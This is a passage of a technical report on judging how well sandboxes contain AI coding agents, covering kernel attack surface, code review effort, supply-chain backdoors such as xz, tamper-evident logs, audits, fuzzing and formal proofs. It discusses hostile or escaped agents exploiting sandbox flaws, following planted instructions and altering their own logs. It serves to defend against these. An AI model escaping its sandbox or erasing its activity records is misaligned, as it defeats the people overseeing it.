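
| Effect on the program in the imagined system | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided that a mathematical proof covers the microkernel | 12 | 11% |
| It loses a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can read or change some of its data, but can't control the whole system | 43 | 38% |
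| As bad as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

The first two rows add up to the 40 per cent of cases that a verified microkernel would have eliminated. The headline figure, that 96 per cent would no longer be critical, covers every row except the last. It includes the 43 cases in which an attacker could still read or alter data, so it may not reassure a team that is protecting login keys.

Two flaws show how the judgements worked. The first was in a driver for wireless USB devices, which could write too much data into memory and so take over the Linux kernel. If the driver had run as a separate program, it could have communicated with little besides the Wi-Fi system. The second was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needs access to a shared hardware connection. The driver can also use that connection to replace the phone's start-up software, so a microkernel made no difference because an attacker could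 take control before any kernel had started.

The study has several weaknesses. The imagined system doesn't exist, so nobody could test whether it would have contained the flaws as the researchers expected. They call their assumption about the program a best case, because most existing programs trust the operating system completely. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Heiser helped to create seL4, and his blog post, microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), calls the design of Linux, Windows and macOS "fundamentally and irreparably broken". The researchers did not score the vulnerabilities blind to the design they favoured.

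The sample also fits AI agents poorly. Choosing flaws by severity score favours those that work across a network over the local ones an agent would use. Of the 115 identifiers, 74 are from 2016 or 2017, and some of those are for phone hardware that servers don't have.

The study is still useful for choosing a sandbox, if the team is clear about what the study measured. Biggs and colleagues took the same errors and moved most of them to places where they could do less damage. They did not show that a small kernel has fewer errors per line. A microVM limits damage in a similar way, because an error in the file system the agent uses is in the guest's kernel rather than the host's.

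Few teams could easily switch to a microkernel. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser himself says it is hard to use. *safeL4* (2026), a paper on microkernels in safe programming languages, reports that microkernels still run mainly in embedded and safety-critical systems. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024) recommends dividing an existing kernel into compartments as a more gradual way to make a system safer.

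### Whether larger programs have more vulnerabilities

Biggs and colleagues cite two earlier studies of errors in software generally. Les Hatton estimated in 1997 that programs had 6 faults per 1,000 lines on average, and 0.5 to 1 at best. Parastoo Mohagheghi and colleagues estimated 1 to 3 in 2004, and Heiser still uses that range as a rule of thumb. At these rates, a very large program is bound to have more errors than a very small one. But the estimates differ by a factor of twelve, so we can't use them to tell which of two similarly sized programs has fewer errors. They also include errors of every kind, most of which don't help an attacker.

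The number of known vulnerabilities depends on more than the size of the code. *BULKHEAD* (2024), a paper on dividing the Linux kernel into isolated parts, counts 2,814 kernel CVEs over about a decade to 2023. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 in the two years to May 2026, roughly six times the yearly rate. The kernel has not grown nearly that fast. A more likely explanation is that the kernel's developers now assign CVE identifiers themselves, after releasing a fix.

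Flaws are also spread unevenly through the code. *BULKHEAD* examined flaws reported by the testing tool Syzkaller and found about 5.8 per cent of them in the core kernel, close to the share in each of two networking components, one for IPv6 and one for filtering traffic. Syzkaller finds flaws only in code that its users direct it to test, so these figures partly reflect where people have looked. Heiser regards device drivers as the most complex and error-prone part of an operating system. He contrasts a 569-line network driver, which a second-year student wrote for an seL4-based system, with the 4,775-line Linux driver for the same hardware.

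The engines have too few CVEs for a useful comparison. Over the same two years, runc had four in 310,000 lines and Firecracker had two in 85,000. runc had more in total but fewer per line, and one or two new reports could change either result. Code size is a fair guide when one program is hundreds of times larger than another, as Linux is than Firecracker, but it is a poor basis for ranking Firecracker against libkrun.

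### Estimating latent flaws

A latent flaw is one that nobody has found yet. A team can make a rough estimate of how many an agent could reach:

flaws within reach = lines of code × share of the code within reach × flaws per line

The share within reach is the hardest of these to find. *MultiK* (2019), which describes a project that gave each application its own cut-down Linux kernel, offers some clues. It examined 72 CVEs in Linux 4.4.1 and found only 23 (32 per cent) in the kernel built for the project. The others were in optional modules that hadn't been loaded. Removing the code behind system calls that the application didn't use left an average of six (8 per cent of the original 72), and finer trimming left about three (4 per cent).

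These percentages are shares of known flaws, not of lines of code, and the researchers tested only a web server and two performance tools. A coding agent that builds and tests whatever a project contains would need more of the kernel. The percentages are still a better starting point than a guess, so the table below applies them to the 32.4 million lines of Linux.

For the microVM, the table assumes that the agent can reach all of Firecracker. The agent can also reach KVM and whatever other kernel code handles Firecracker's requests. The 1 and 4 per cent in the last two rows are illustrative assumptions about how much kernel code that is. The last three columns use densities of 0.5, 3 and 6 flaws per 1,000 lines.

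| Boundary and code within reach | Lines | At 0.5 | At 3 | At 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container, 32% of the kernel | 10.4 million | 5,200 | 31,000 | 62,000 |
| Container, 8% of the kernel | 2.6 million | 1,300 | 7,800 | 16,000 |
| Container, 4% of the kernel | 1.3 million | 650 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| MicroVM, Firecracker alone | 85,000 | 43 | 255 | 510 |
| MicroVM, Firecracker and 1% of the kernel | 409,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
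| MicroVM, Firecracker and 4% of the kernel | 1.4 million | 690 | 4,100 | 8,300 |

The choice of flaw density changes every row by a factor of twelve, but it doesn't affect the comparison between a container and a microVM if both have the same density. They may not, because a program's age and language can affect its density. The share of the kernel within reach matters much more to the comparison. With 32 per cent of the kernel exposed, the container has about 120 times as many flaws within reach as Firecracker alone. With 4 per cent exposed in both cases, the microVM has slightly more flaws within reach than the container, because it adds Firecracker to the same amount of kernel code.

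That last comparison probably makes the microVM look worse than it is, because the calculation counts every flaw as if it were enough for an escape. A single flaw in the container's kernel may be enough, but a flaw in Firecracker gives the agent control of a process on the host, and a filter may still limit what that process can do. The agent may therefore also need a flaw in the host's kernel. The calculation also gives a typing error in a log message the same weight as a flaw that exposes the whole machine. Even at the lowest density, Biggs and colleagues estimate that Linux had about 13,000 bugs in 2018, while only 115 critical vulnerabilities were on record.

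A team can use this table to see which missing fact would change its decision most. Here, that fact is how much of the host's kernel the agent can reach. The team shouldn't present a number from the table as the risk of an escape.

### When to look at interfaces instead

gVisor adds to the lines of code a container must trust, because the container still depends on the whole Linux kernel and now depends on gVisor's Sentry as well. *BULKHEAD* makes a similar criticism of earlier designs that protect a kernel by adding a layer. But the agent's system calls go to the Sentry, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a filter limits the Sentry to 84 system calls on the host, whereas Docker's standard filter always allows a container 361. They classed all four of runc's recent CVEs as escapes and none of gVisor's three. Those numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if the extra layer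 helps.

The privileges code runs with can also matter more than its length. One of Firecracker's two recent CVEs was in the jailer, a helper program that needs wide powers on the host to set up Firecracker's restrictions. The jailer mishandled symbolic links (files that point to other files), which could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. A reader who counted only the code that emulates devices would have missed this flaw.

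Linux divides the powers of its administrator account into separate capabilities, 41 of them in the version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested. gVisor's Sentry held only a few. The microVM engines in E2B, Microsandbox and Arrakis held all 41 by default, although E2B and Arrakis also had system-call filters on the threads that do most of the work. An attacker who took over Microsandbox's engine, libkrun, would have faced neither a reduced set of capabilities nor a system-call filter. libkrun has the fewest lines of code of the engines in the table of line counts, so a team that chose by line count alone would have picked the engine with the least protection around it in this test.

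A product can also disable protections that its small engine supports. Daytona's default installation starts every container with Docker's "privileged" setting, which is hard-coded. That setting switches off the standard seccomp filter and AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs, and it prevents the user from turning on two other protections. runc supports all of these protections. Because the problem is a single setting in Daytona, neither reading all of runc's code nor counting Daytona's lines would reveal it.

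The width of the interface is a better guide than line count when a team is choosing between different kinds of boundary on the same host. A container and a microVM both depend on the host's Linux kernel, so the line count for each includes the kernel's 32 million lines, but they expose very different parts of it to the agent. Line counts are more useful when the interfaces are alike, such as when comparing two virtual machine monitors that offer the same devices. They also matter to anyone who has to read the code or prove it correct. Heiser estimates that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the effort.

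A count of interfaces can mislead because some expose more code than others. The system call ioctl carries commands to many kinds of device driver, so allowing it may expose more code than allowing a dozen simpler calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also warn that a small attack surface limits which code an agent can reach but not how many errors that code contains. The team with the overnight coding agent could first remove every virtual device the agent doesn't need and block the system calls its engine never makes. It could then count the lines of code the agent can still reach, which are the ones most worth reading.

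## Checking whether the code and its builds can be inspected

After picking out the code most worth reading, the team needs to be able to get the source and check that the installed program was built from it. Vendors call software "auditable" when outsiders can do both, but they also use the word for a sandbox that keeps a record of the agent's actions which the agent can't alter. Software can be auditable in only one of these senses. For example, anyone can download the source of bubblewrap, but it keeps no record of what an agent does. A closed hosted service can still keep excellent logs.

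### What to look for in the source

The team should look for the source code of everything in its inventory that confines the agent, including the launcher, the proxy and the scripts that build them. The source should match the version the team runs, since the newest code may differ. Product surveys aren't reliable enough to replace this search. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, lists E2B and Daytona as services that customers can't run locally, yet Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied self-hosted copies of both.

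A design document explains what the boundary is meant to do, so a reader can check the code against it. A good one also lists the boundary's known gaps. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox built around Firecracker and matches each of an attacker's likely goals with the mechanism that should stop it. It also lists what the sandbox does not guarantee and discloses that the sandbox runs Firecracker without the jailer.

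Design documents also go out of date. NanoClaw is an open-source program that runs personal AI agents in containers. One of its security documents describes these containers as "lightweight Linux VMs". That was true of Apple's container software, which NanoClaw once supported on Macs. On a Linux server, NanoClaw normally uses ordinary Docker containers, which aren't virtual machines.

A security policy should explain how to report a flaw, how soon the maintainers will reply, which versions receive fixes and what they count as a vulnerability. The team can compare these promises with public reports. For example, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17433* describes an authorisation flaw in NanoClaw and states that the project had not responded to an early report.

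To check dependencies, the team should read the lock file, which records the exact version of every library that a build downloads. The dependency count on a project's front page usually covers only the libraries that the project lists directly, and each of those may depend on others.

### How long the reading takes

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code. CMCrossroads, reporting on a large case study of code reviews, sets limits of 500 lines an hour and 400 lines at a sitting. Reviewers also tire, and according to a summary by Conley, they find defects more slowly after about an hour.

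The table assumes that one reviewer manages four hours of careful reading a day. The count for QEMU comes from the hosting company Northflank.

| Code | Lines | Reviewer-days at 200 lines an hour | Reviewer-days at 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw, February 2026 | 3,000 | 4 | 1.5 |
| NanoClaw, October 2026 | 29,300 | 37 | 15 |
| Firecracker | 85,000 | 106 | 43 |
| QEMU | 2 million | 2,500 | 1,000 |

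At the slower rate, one person would need about eleven working years to read QEMU. Firecracker would take about five months, or three if Northflank's lower count of 50,000 lines is right.

These figures are optimistic, because the developers in the 2009 study had written the code themselves, and they still missed up to half of the defects. Someone new to the code would probably read more slowly, and would find a deliberately disguised flaw even harder to spot. The code also keeps changing, so the team would have to read every update. A team with one reviewer and one week can read about 4,000 lines, so it should spend that week on the code that handles the agent's input, such as one virtual device or the part of the launcher that collects output.

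### NanoClaw: what users could read and what anyone has read

Gavriel Cohen, NanoClaw's founder, kept the program small so that people could check it. In February, Cohen (2026) wrote in *Don't trust AI agents* that it had about 3,000 lines, and claimed that a competent developer could review them all in an afternoon. In a four-hour afternoon, that would have meant reading 750 lines an hour, well above both published rates. By October, NanoClaw's website listed about 29,300 lines in 200 files and still said they could be understood in "an afternoon", which would mean reading more than 7,000 lines an hour. Cohen didn't explain what his earlier figure included, so some of the growth may come from a different way of counting. NanoClaw is still about a fifteenth of the size of OpenClaw, the older program it competes with.

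Even a user who read all 29,300 lines would have read only part of the code that confines the agent. NanoClaw starts the containers, but Docker and the host's kernel keep the agent inside them. A separate program, OneCLI's Agent Vault, holds the passwords and keys.

Docker (2026) promotes NanoClaw's code as "fully auditable", which means that users could audit it. The project's 31,000 GitHub stars don't show that anyone has, because giving a star takes one click. Cohen makes the same point in Software Engineering Daily's *Episode 1943* (2026), arguing that people should check the code themselves. But his design makes it harder for them to share that work. NanoClaw encourages users to have a coding agent customize their copy, so a published review of the main version may not cover the copy a team runs.

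The developers use AI agents to review proposed changes and test them in a virtual machine, and a person decides whether to accept each one. Cohen calls the agents' reviews "somewhat useful".

Some outsiders have clearly read the code. In May 2026 the security company VulnCheck published *NanoClaw Host/Container Filesystem Boundary Vulnerability via Outbound Attachment Handling* (2026), a CVE record that credits an outside researcher, Chia Min Jun Lennon. NanoClaw's host program collects files that agents want to send, but it did not stay within the folder set aside for them. The flaw, which had a severity score of 8.8, let a hostile agent make the program read other files on the host and, in some cases, delete folders. Seven weeks later INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026) described a similar error, in which the host program followed symbolic links when it copied attachments. OSV's *NanoClaw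 < 2.1.17* covers a third flaw, a missing check on who may approve an agent's privileged actions.

Cohen had called the container boundary "the hard security layer", and none of these three flaws broke it. They were in the program outside the container that handles messages and files, a kind of component that a one-line product description leaves out. Open source made it easier for outsiders to find and report the flaws. But all three had still reached released versions, even though the program's main selling point was that people could read its code.

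### Why readable source is not enough

Even a perfect reading of the source can miss a backdoor. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a C compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so Thompson added a second alteration that put both alterations into any new version of the compiler it compiled. He could then delete them from the source. The source for both the compiler and the login program would be clean, but compiling it would still produce a login program with a backdoor.

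Thompson's case was a demonstration, but the attack on xz, a compression package found on most Linux systems, was real. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian Linux were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, traced the delay, and published the cause on 29 March 2024. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) explains that most of the hostile code was in xz's public repository, disguised as compressed files for tests. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download and build. Julien Malka points out that the test files were a good hiding place because a compression program normally has compressed test files.

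A reviewer who read the repository would therefore have read different source from what Debian compiled. A list of dependencies could also have missed xz, because the target, OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, doesn't use xz directly. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, and systemd's library depends on xz. Freund concluded that the person who had added the files was probably involved, because that person had also discussed supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Freund found the compromised versions by measuring delays rather than by reading code, when they had barely spread beyond pre-release systems.

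### Tying a program to its source

Three kinds of evidence can connect an installed program to its published source: reproducible builds, signed releases and build provenance.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. Independent groups can then rebuild the program and compare their files with the official one. If the files match, nobody tampered with the official file after the source left the repository, unless the same tampering affected everyone who rebuilt it.

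A match doesn't show that the source is harmless. Two groups that built xz from the poisoned archive could have produced identical files, both with the backdoor. It would have been useful to compare a build from the archive with a build from the repository. Matching builds don't rule out Thompson's attack either, because everyone may have used the same altered compiler. David A. Wheeler proposed a remedy called diverse double-compiling. A second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source, and the resulting program compiles that source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, the compiler matches its source, unless someone has altered both compilers in the same way.

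A signed release carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. The signature shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Sigstore, a signing system, ties signatures to an online identity and records them in a public log. The package services PyPI, npm and Maven Central use it, according to TNG's *nono*, the description of an agent sandbox by Sigstore's creator. A signature doesn't show how the signer produced the file. The xz archives came from the project's own release page, so a valid signature would only have confirmed where they came from.

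Build provenance is a signed statement of the source, build system and instructions used to produce a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how far a user can rely on it. At build level 1, the statement exists, but the developer could have made it up. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also stops builds from interfering with one another and prevents the build's own commands from accessing the signing key.

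Level 3 provenance would have made the xz attack harder. A build service that worked only from the repository could not have included a line that existed only in an archive, so the attacker would have had to put it in the repository, where reviewers could see it. But the user still has to trust the build service, and a program's level doesn't cover its libraries. Provenance also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the source.

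The team should check which of these the engine and the product each offer, and verify them at installation, because a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. Many products offer less. Tracekit Box downloads specific versions of Firecracker and a guest kernel, and compares each with a stored checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. This ensures that every user gets the same file, but it doesn't show which source code the file was built from. A team with enough time can avoid much of this problem by building the engine from the source code it has reviewed.

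### Records that the agent cannot alter

If a programmer finds in the morning that a key has leaked, the team will want to know what the agent did overnight. If the agent could edit the log, it may have removed the evidence.

A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. Each entry includes a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that keeps such a chain on a different machine from the agent. Someone with enough access could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate every digest. Only a copy of the latest digest, stored somewhere that person can't reach, would reveal the change.

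Hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another such recorder, explicitly leaves completeness out of its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test is small and comes from a preprint, but the difference is to be expected, because software that leaves out an event can still build a valid chain from the rest.

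The most complete record therefore comes from a point that the agent can't avoid. Tracekit Box gives its virtual machine no network card. Network connections, the use of secrets and changes to the project must pass through a program on the host, which has a separate signer approve and record each one. If the signer is unavailable, the sandbox stops. Ghosh acknowledges that the log doesn't show what happens inside the virtual machine unless it crosses the boundary, or what the agent sends to a permitted server over most encrypted connections. The signer currently runs on the same machine as the rest of the host software, so an agent that escaped and gained full control of the host could tamper with the signer. For stronger assurance, Ghosh recommends a witness on another machine.

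Whoever controls the log can alter it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes) requires trust in its operator if the operator also runs the system being logged. This matters little to a team checking its own agent, but much more to a customer relying on a provider's log after a breach at the provider.

A short trial will show how good a product's records are. The team can have a sandboxed command change a file, contact a permitted server and try to contact a forbidden one, then check whether all three events appear in the log. It can try to delete the log from inside the sandbox. It can also switch off the logging service and see whether the agent keeps working without a record.

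### Hosted sandboxes and SOC 2 reports

With a hosted sandbox, the customer usually can't do any of the source and build checks. Open-source code helps only partly, because a provider such as E2B may not disclose which version it runs, and its settings may differ from the published ones. Tests from inside the sandbox can't supply the missing information. In a microVM, for example, a command that checks the kernel version returns the guest kernel's version, not the host's.

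Providers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the provider's controls were well designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

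The controls mostly cover how the company operates, such as who can log in to its servers, who approves changes and how staff respond to incidents. An auditor may confirm that the provider installed security fixes within its own deadline without checking whether code in one customer's sandbox can reach another's. A clean Type 2 report is therefore decent evidence that the provider is well run, but weak evidence about the engine. The customer should check that the report's system description includes the sandbox service, and read the auditor's exceptions and the list of controls that the provider leaves to its customers.

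Andronchik and Lokhmakov list areas to check at the level of the product, beyond the engine. They include default settings, the origin of images and templates, network controls, the handling of secrets and the interface through which customers send commands. A customer can turn these into requests for documents:

- a description of the architecture that names the engine and says whether customers ever share a kernel
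- the versions of the engine and host kernel now in use, with the dates of recent updates
- the system-call filter, privileges and virtual devices that apply to each sandbox
- a software bill of materials, which lists every component and its version, and the provenance of the standard images
- the full report of the latest commissioned security audit, including its scope
- contract terms on reporting breaches, announcing a change of engine and giving customers their logs

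A provider may refuse to give version numbers, saying they would help attackers. The customer can then ask for a contractual deadline for installing critical fixes. A deadline gives weaker assurance than seeing the version, but the customer can enforce it.

### What certificates attest

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The maker writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. An approved laboratory then tests the product against that document. The certificate applies only to a particular version in a particular configuration, so after a later security fix, a customer may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. The evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how many threats the product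 defends against.

The assumptions behind a certificate can make it irrelevant to AI agents. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a set of requirements that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". An overnight agent that may be following an attacker's planted instructions does not fit that description, so the team should read the threats and assumptions in the security target before looking at the level.

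SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms) adapts Common Criteria to the chips and basic software inside connected devices. Of its five levels, the lowest is based on the developer's own assessment, and from level 3 the evaluators normally work from the source code. Device makers can reuse the certificates of a device's parts, which saves money when one chip goes into hundreds of products. A team could learn something from a SESIP certificate about a small hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) for embedded devices, but little about a cloud service built around that hypervisor.

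The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is a European Union law that will affect many more sandboxes than certification does. It requires hardware and software sold in the EU to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and it requires makers to supply security updates for a stated period. Stricter rules apply to "important" products, which are divided into Class I and Class II, and to "critical" products. Annex III puts hypervisors and container runtime systems in Class II, the higher of the two important classes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives a technical description of each category.

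A product's class depends on its core function, so an agent tool doesn't fall into Class II just because it includes a container runtime. The Act may not cover a hosted sandbox at all, because the Act applies to remote processing only as part of a product that someone sells, and other EU laws cover most pure cloud services.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu, makers of Class II products can't assess their own compliance and must involve an outside body. But the Act lets makers of free and open-source software in the important classes assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation. Several engines in this field are open source, so a company that sells one could comply without outside examination. The team could then read the published documentation itself.

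Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. By then, as Docker's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes, the technical documentation must include a software bill of materials, although makers don't have to give it to customers.

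The detailed standard for this category is unfinished. In April 2026, the standards body ETSI published an interim draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* (2026), and warned that it expected substantial changes. A later draft, 1.0.1, sets out technical requirements and criteria for assessing them. A vendor that claims in 2026 to meet the standard can only mean a draft, so a team should ask which one and who did the assessment.

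## What audits, fuzzing, proofs and escape tests show

A team that has read the source and matched it to the installed program knows what code it depends on, but not how well that code resists attack. Evidence of that comes from people and tools that have tried to break the software, and occasionally from a proof that certain failures can't happen. Vendors tend to cite such evidence in a phrase, such as "independently audited", which may be accurate but refer to only one component in a version from years ago. The team therefore has to find out exactly what was tested.

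### Audits

In a security audit, the software's maker or a sponsor pays specialists to look for flaws for a fixed number of days. They read the code, run it, try to break it, and write a report that grades each finding by severity. The maker then fixes the flaws, and in a thorough audit the specialists check the fixes. An audit shows only which flaws those specialists found in that version in the time they had. If they found nothing serious, the code may be sound or they may have had too few days.

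The number of reviewer-days gives a rough idea of how much code the auditors could have read. Suppose an audit of Firecracker takes 20 reviewer-days. At the published rates of 200 to 500 lines an hour, with four hours of careful reading a day, the auditors could read 16,000 to 40,000 of its 85,000 lines. More than half would go unread, so the scope section matters as much as the findings. It should list the components examined and those left out, and include whether the auditors had the source code or only a customer's account. METR's review of the OpenAI incident was not a code audit, but it is a good model because the reviewers gave the number of days and listed what they had not checked.

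The audited version matters because the code keeps changing after the audit. The maintainers of runc publish an audit by the security firm Cure53 alongside their code. In November 2025, years after that audit, they disclosed three escape flaws on the same day. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that all three were variations of the same kind of error in how runc sets up a container's file systems, as were at least three older runc flaws. A team reading an audit should compare its findings with later CVEs. If the same kind of error keeps returning, the maintainers have been fixing individual mistakes without removing the cause.

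A long list of minor findings suggests that the auditors looked hard, and a report with no findings may come from an audit with a narrow scope. Severity grades, like CVE scores, can understate the danger from an agent that is already on the machine. For each serious finding, the team should check that its own product includes the release that contains the fix.

Auditors can also object to a design, which automated tools rarely do. An example comes from Cloud Hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor behind the sandbox product Arrakis, and it also shows what can go wrong with fuzzing.

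### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find any that make it crash. It needs a harness, a short program that passes each input to one component, such as a virtual disk. Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer saves it in a collection called a corpus and generates variations on it. Coverage is the share of the code that the inputs have reached. Many memory errors don't cause an immediate crash, so testers usually add a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory.

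If a fuzzer has run for months with a sanitizer, reached most of the code that an agent can reach, and stopped finding new crashes, the easily found errors in that code are probably gone. No audit can try as many inputs. But a fuzzer detects only the failures that testers have configured it to detect, usually crashes, so it can easily miss the silent errors that concerned Saltzer and Schroeder.

High code coverage doesn't show that a program is well tested, because reaching a line once doesn't test it in every state the program can be in. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a modified version of Syzkaller, the standard fuzzer for the Linux kernel, that raised coverage by only 4.6 to 7 per cent but produced two to three times as many crashes. They also warn against comparing coverage between projects, since different fuzzers count different things. A team can reasonably use coverage to see whether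 one project's testing is improving.

Code that no test reaches can stay faulty for many years. Fuzzers run continuously on the Linux kernel, yet in July 2026 a researcher disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had been in KVM since 2010. Krell, a security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, says most installations don't run the faulty code. It runs when someone starts one virtual machine inside another, which requires an optional feature called nested virtualization. A test campaign that never turned on that feature could cover most of the other code and still miss the flaw.

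A project can also have a harness without running it. In May 2026 Cloud Hypervisor had 18 harnesses, including one for the virtual disk, but its automated checks on proposed changes only compiled them. This kept the harnesses up to date as the code around them changed, but did not test that code.

On 14 May the project released a fix for a flaw in the virtual disk code. NVD's *CVE-2026-45782*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it as a use-after-free, meaning that the monitor freed memory that the host's kernel was still using. The flaw affected every version from 21.0 until the fix in 51.2 and had a severity score of 8.9. The project's advisory warned that it could lead to a full escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute the discovery to a manual audit by Demi Marie Obenour of Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates programs in virtual machines.

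They regard this as their strongest evidence for running harnesses on a schedule. The evidence is suggestive, but they did not run the disk harness to see whether it would have found the flaw. The error arose in the asynchronous code, which lets the monitor carry on with other work while the host's kernel reads or writes the disk. A harness that used the simpler synchronous code would never have reached the error, and even one that used the asynchronous code would have needed the right timing to trigger it. The case shows that the project had a suitable tool and wasn't using it, and that one careful reader found a flaw that had gone unnoticed through years of releases.

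Obenour (2026), in *[PATCH] tools*, called the asynchronous code "far too subtle" and switched it off in Spectrum OS, another system built on virtual machines, even though a fix was available. She acknowledged that the synchronous code had its own weaknesses but found it easier to reason about, a judgment that fuzzing could not have provided. A team that runs Cloud Hypervisor and doesn't need the fastest possible disk could also switch off the asynchronous code.

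When a vendor claims that its engine is fuzzed, the team can ask which of these steps the project has taken:

1. The harnesses are in the same repository as the code.
2. Automated checks compile them with every change.
3. A machine runs them on a schedule.
4. The corpus carries over from one run to the next.
5. Outsiders can see the results.

Cloud Hypervisor had taken the first two steps, and gVisor has taken all five. Some projects leave the third step to an outside service. If their build script breaks, the runs can stop without anyone on the project noticing, so the team should ask for the date of the last run. A company may also fuzz its engine privately, in which case outsiders can't tell whether it tests well or not at all.

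The number of CVEs credited to a fuzzer can understate what it finds, because an error that it catches early may never receive a CVE. gVisor's developers usually fix an error months before it receives one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced five recent CVEs in Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. People had found them through internal reviews, academic research and Obenour's audit. These five CVEs are mostly a sample of the errors that fuzzers missed.

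### Proofs

Audits and fuzzing examine some of the ways a program can behave, while formal verification covers all of them, within limits. Engineers write a specification of what the code must do and prove that the code always meets it. A computer program checks every step of the proof.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the first such proof for the seL4 microkernel in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of C and established functional correctness, which means that the kernel does only what its specification allows, whatever calls other programs make to it. This rules out entire kinds of error in the kernel, including use-after-free errors like the one that affected Cloud Hypervisor. Later proofs showed that, under the specification, a program can't read or change data without permission. For some processors, the seL4 team has also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

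The work took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the seL4 proof, and most of the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Heiser's rule is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Firecracker has about ten times as many lines as seL4 had in 2009. If its specification were also ten times as long, the proof would take about a hundred times the effort, or more than 1,000 person-years. This extrapolation is crude, but it helps explain why engineers usually prove only selected parts of large programs.

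The proof assumes, as Heiser explains in his overview of seL4, that the hardware behaves as its makers describe, that the specification expresses what users want, and that the program that checks the proof is sound. The 2009 proof also assumed that the code that starts the kernel and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. It did not cover timing leaks, which reveal information about one program to another that measures how long operations take. The proofs hold only for certain processors and settings, so a team has to check that its own build is covered. Even then, running a Linux virtual machine on seL4 requires a virtual machine monitor, which the proofs don't cover.

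AWS, which develops Firecracker, checks parts of it with a tool called Kani. A programmer writes something like an ordinary test, but Kani checks every possible input up to a set size instead of a few examples. AWS has used it on the code that limits each guest's disk and network use, and on the queues through which a guest exchanges data with its virtual devices. The checks run automatically as the code changes, so they don't go out of date the way an audit does.

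Kani proves chosen properties of chosen functions, which is much less than the seL4 proof covers. The two Firecracker flaws published in 2026 reached users despite the use of Kani. One was in the code that connects virtual devices by PCI, a standard for attaching hardware, and it let a guest write outside the proper area of the monitor's memory. The other was in the jailer, which mishandled symbolic links. A vendor could truthfully say that a product built on Firecracker uses "formally verified components", and a buyer could easily and greatly overestimate how much had been proved.

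The Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in December 2025 for servers with its Graviton5 processors, is closer to seL4. AWS moved the isolation of virtual machines from its main hypervisor into a much smaller component designed to be provable. The company says it has proved that this component protects each virtual machine's data from the others. Customers can use it only by renting a machine that includes it.

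How much that proof helps a team depends on where its agents run. If each agent has its own rented virtual machine, the verified component separates that machine from others. If the team rents one machine and runs ten agents on it in containers, those agents share a Linux kernel that nobody has verified, and the proof doesn't apply to the boundary between them. Before relying on any claim of formal verification, a team should ask for the exact statement proved, the version it applies to and the assumptions behind it.

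### Bounties

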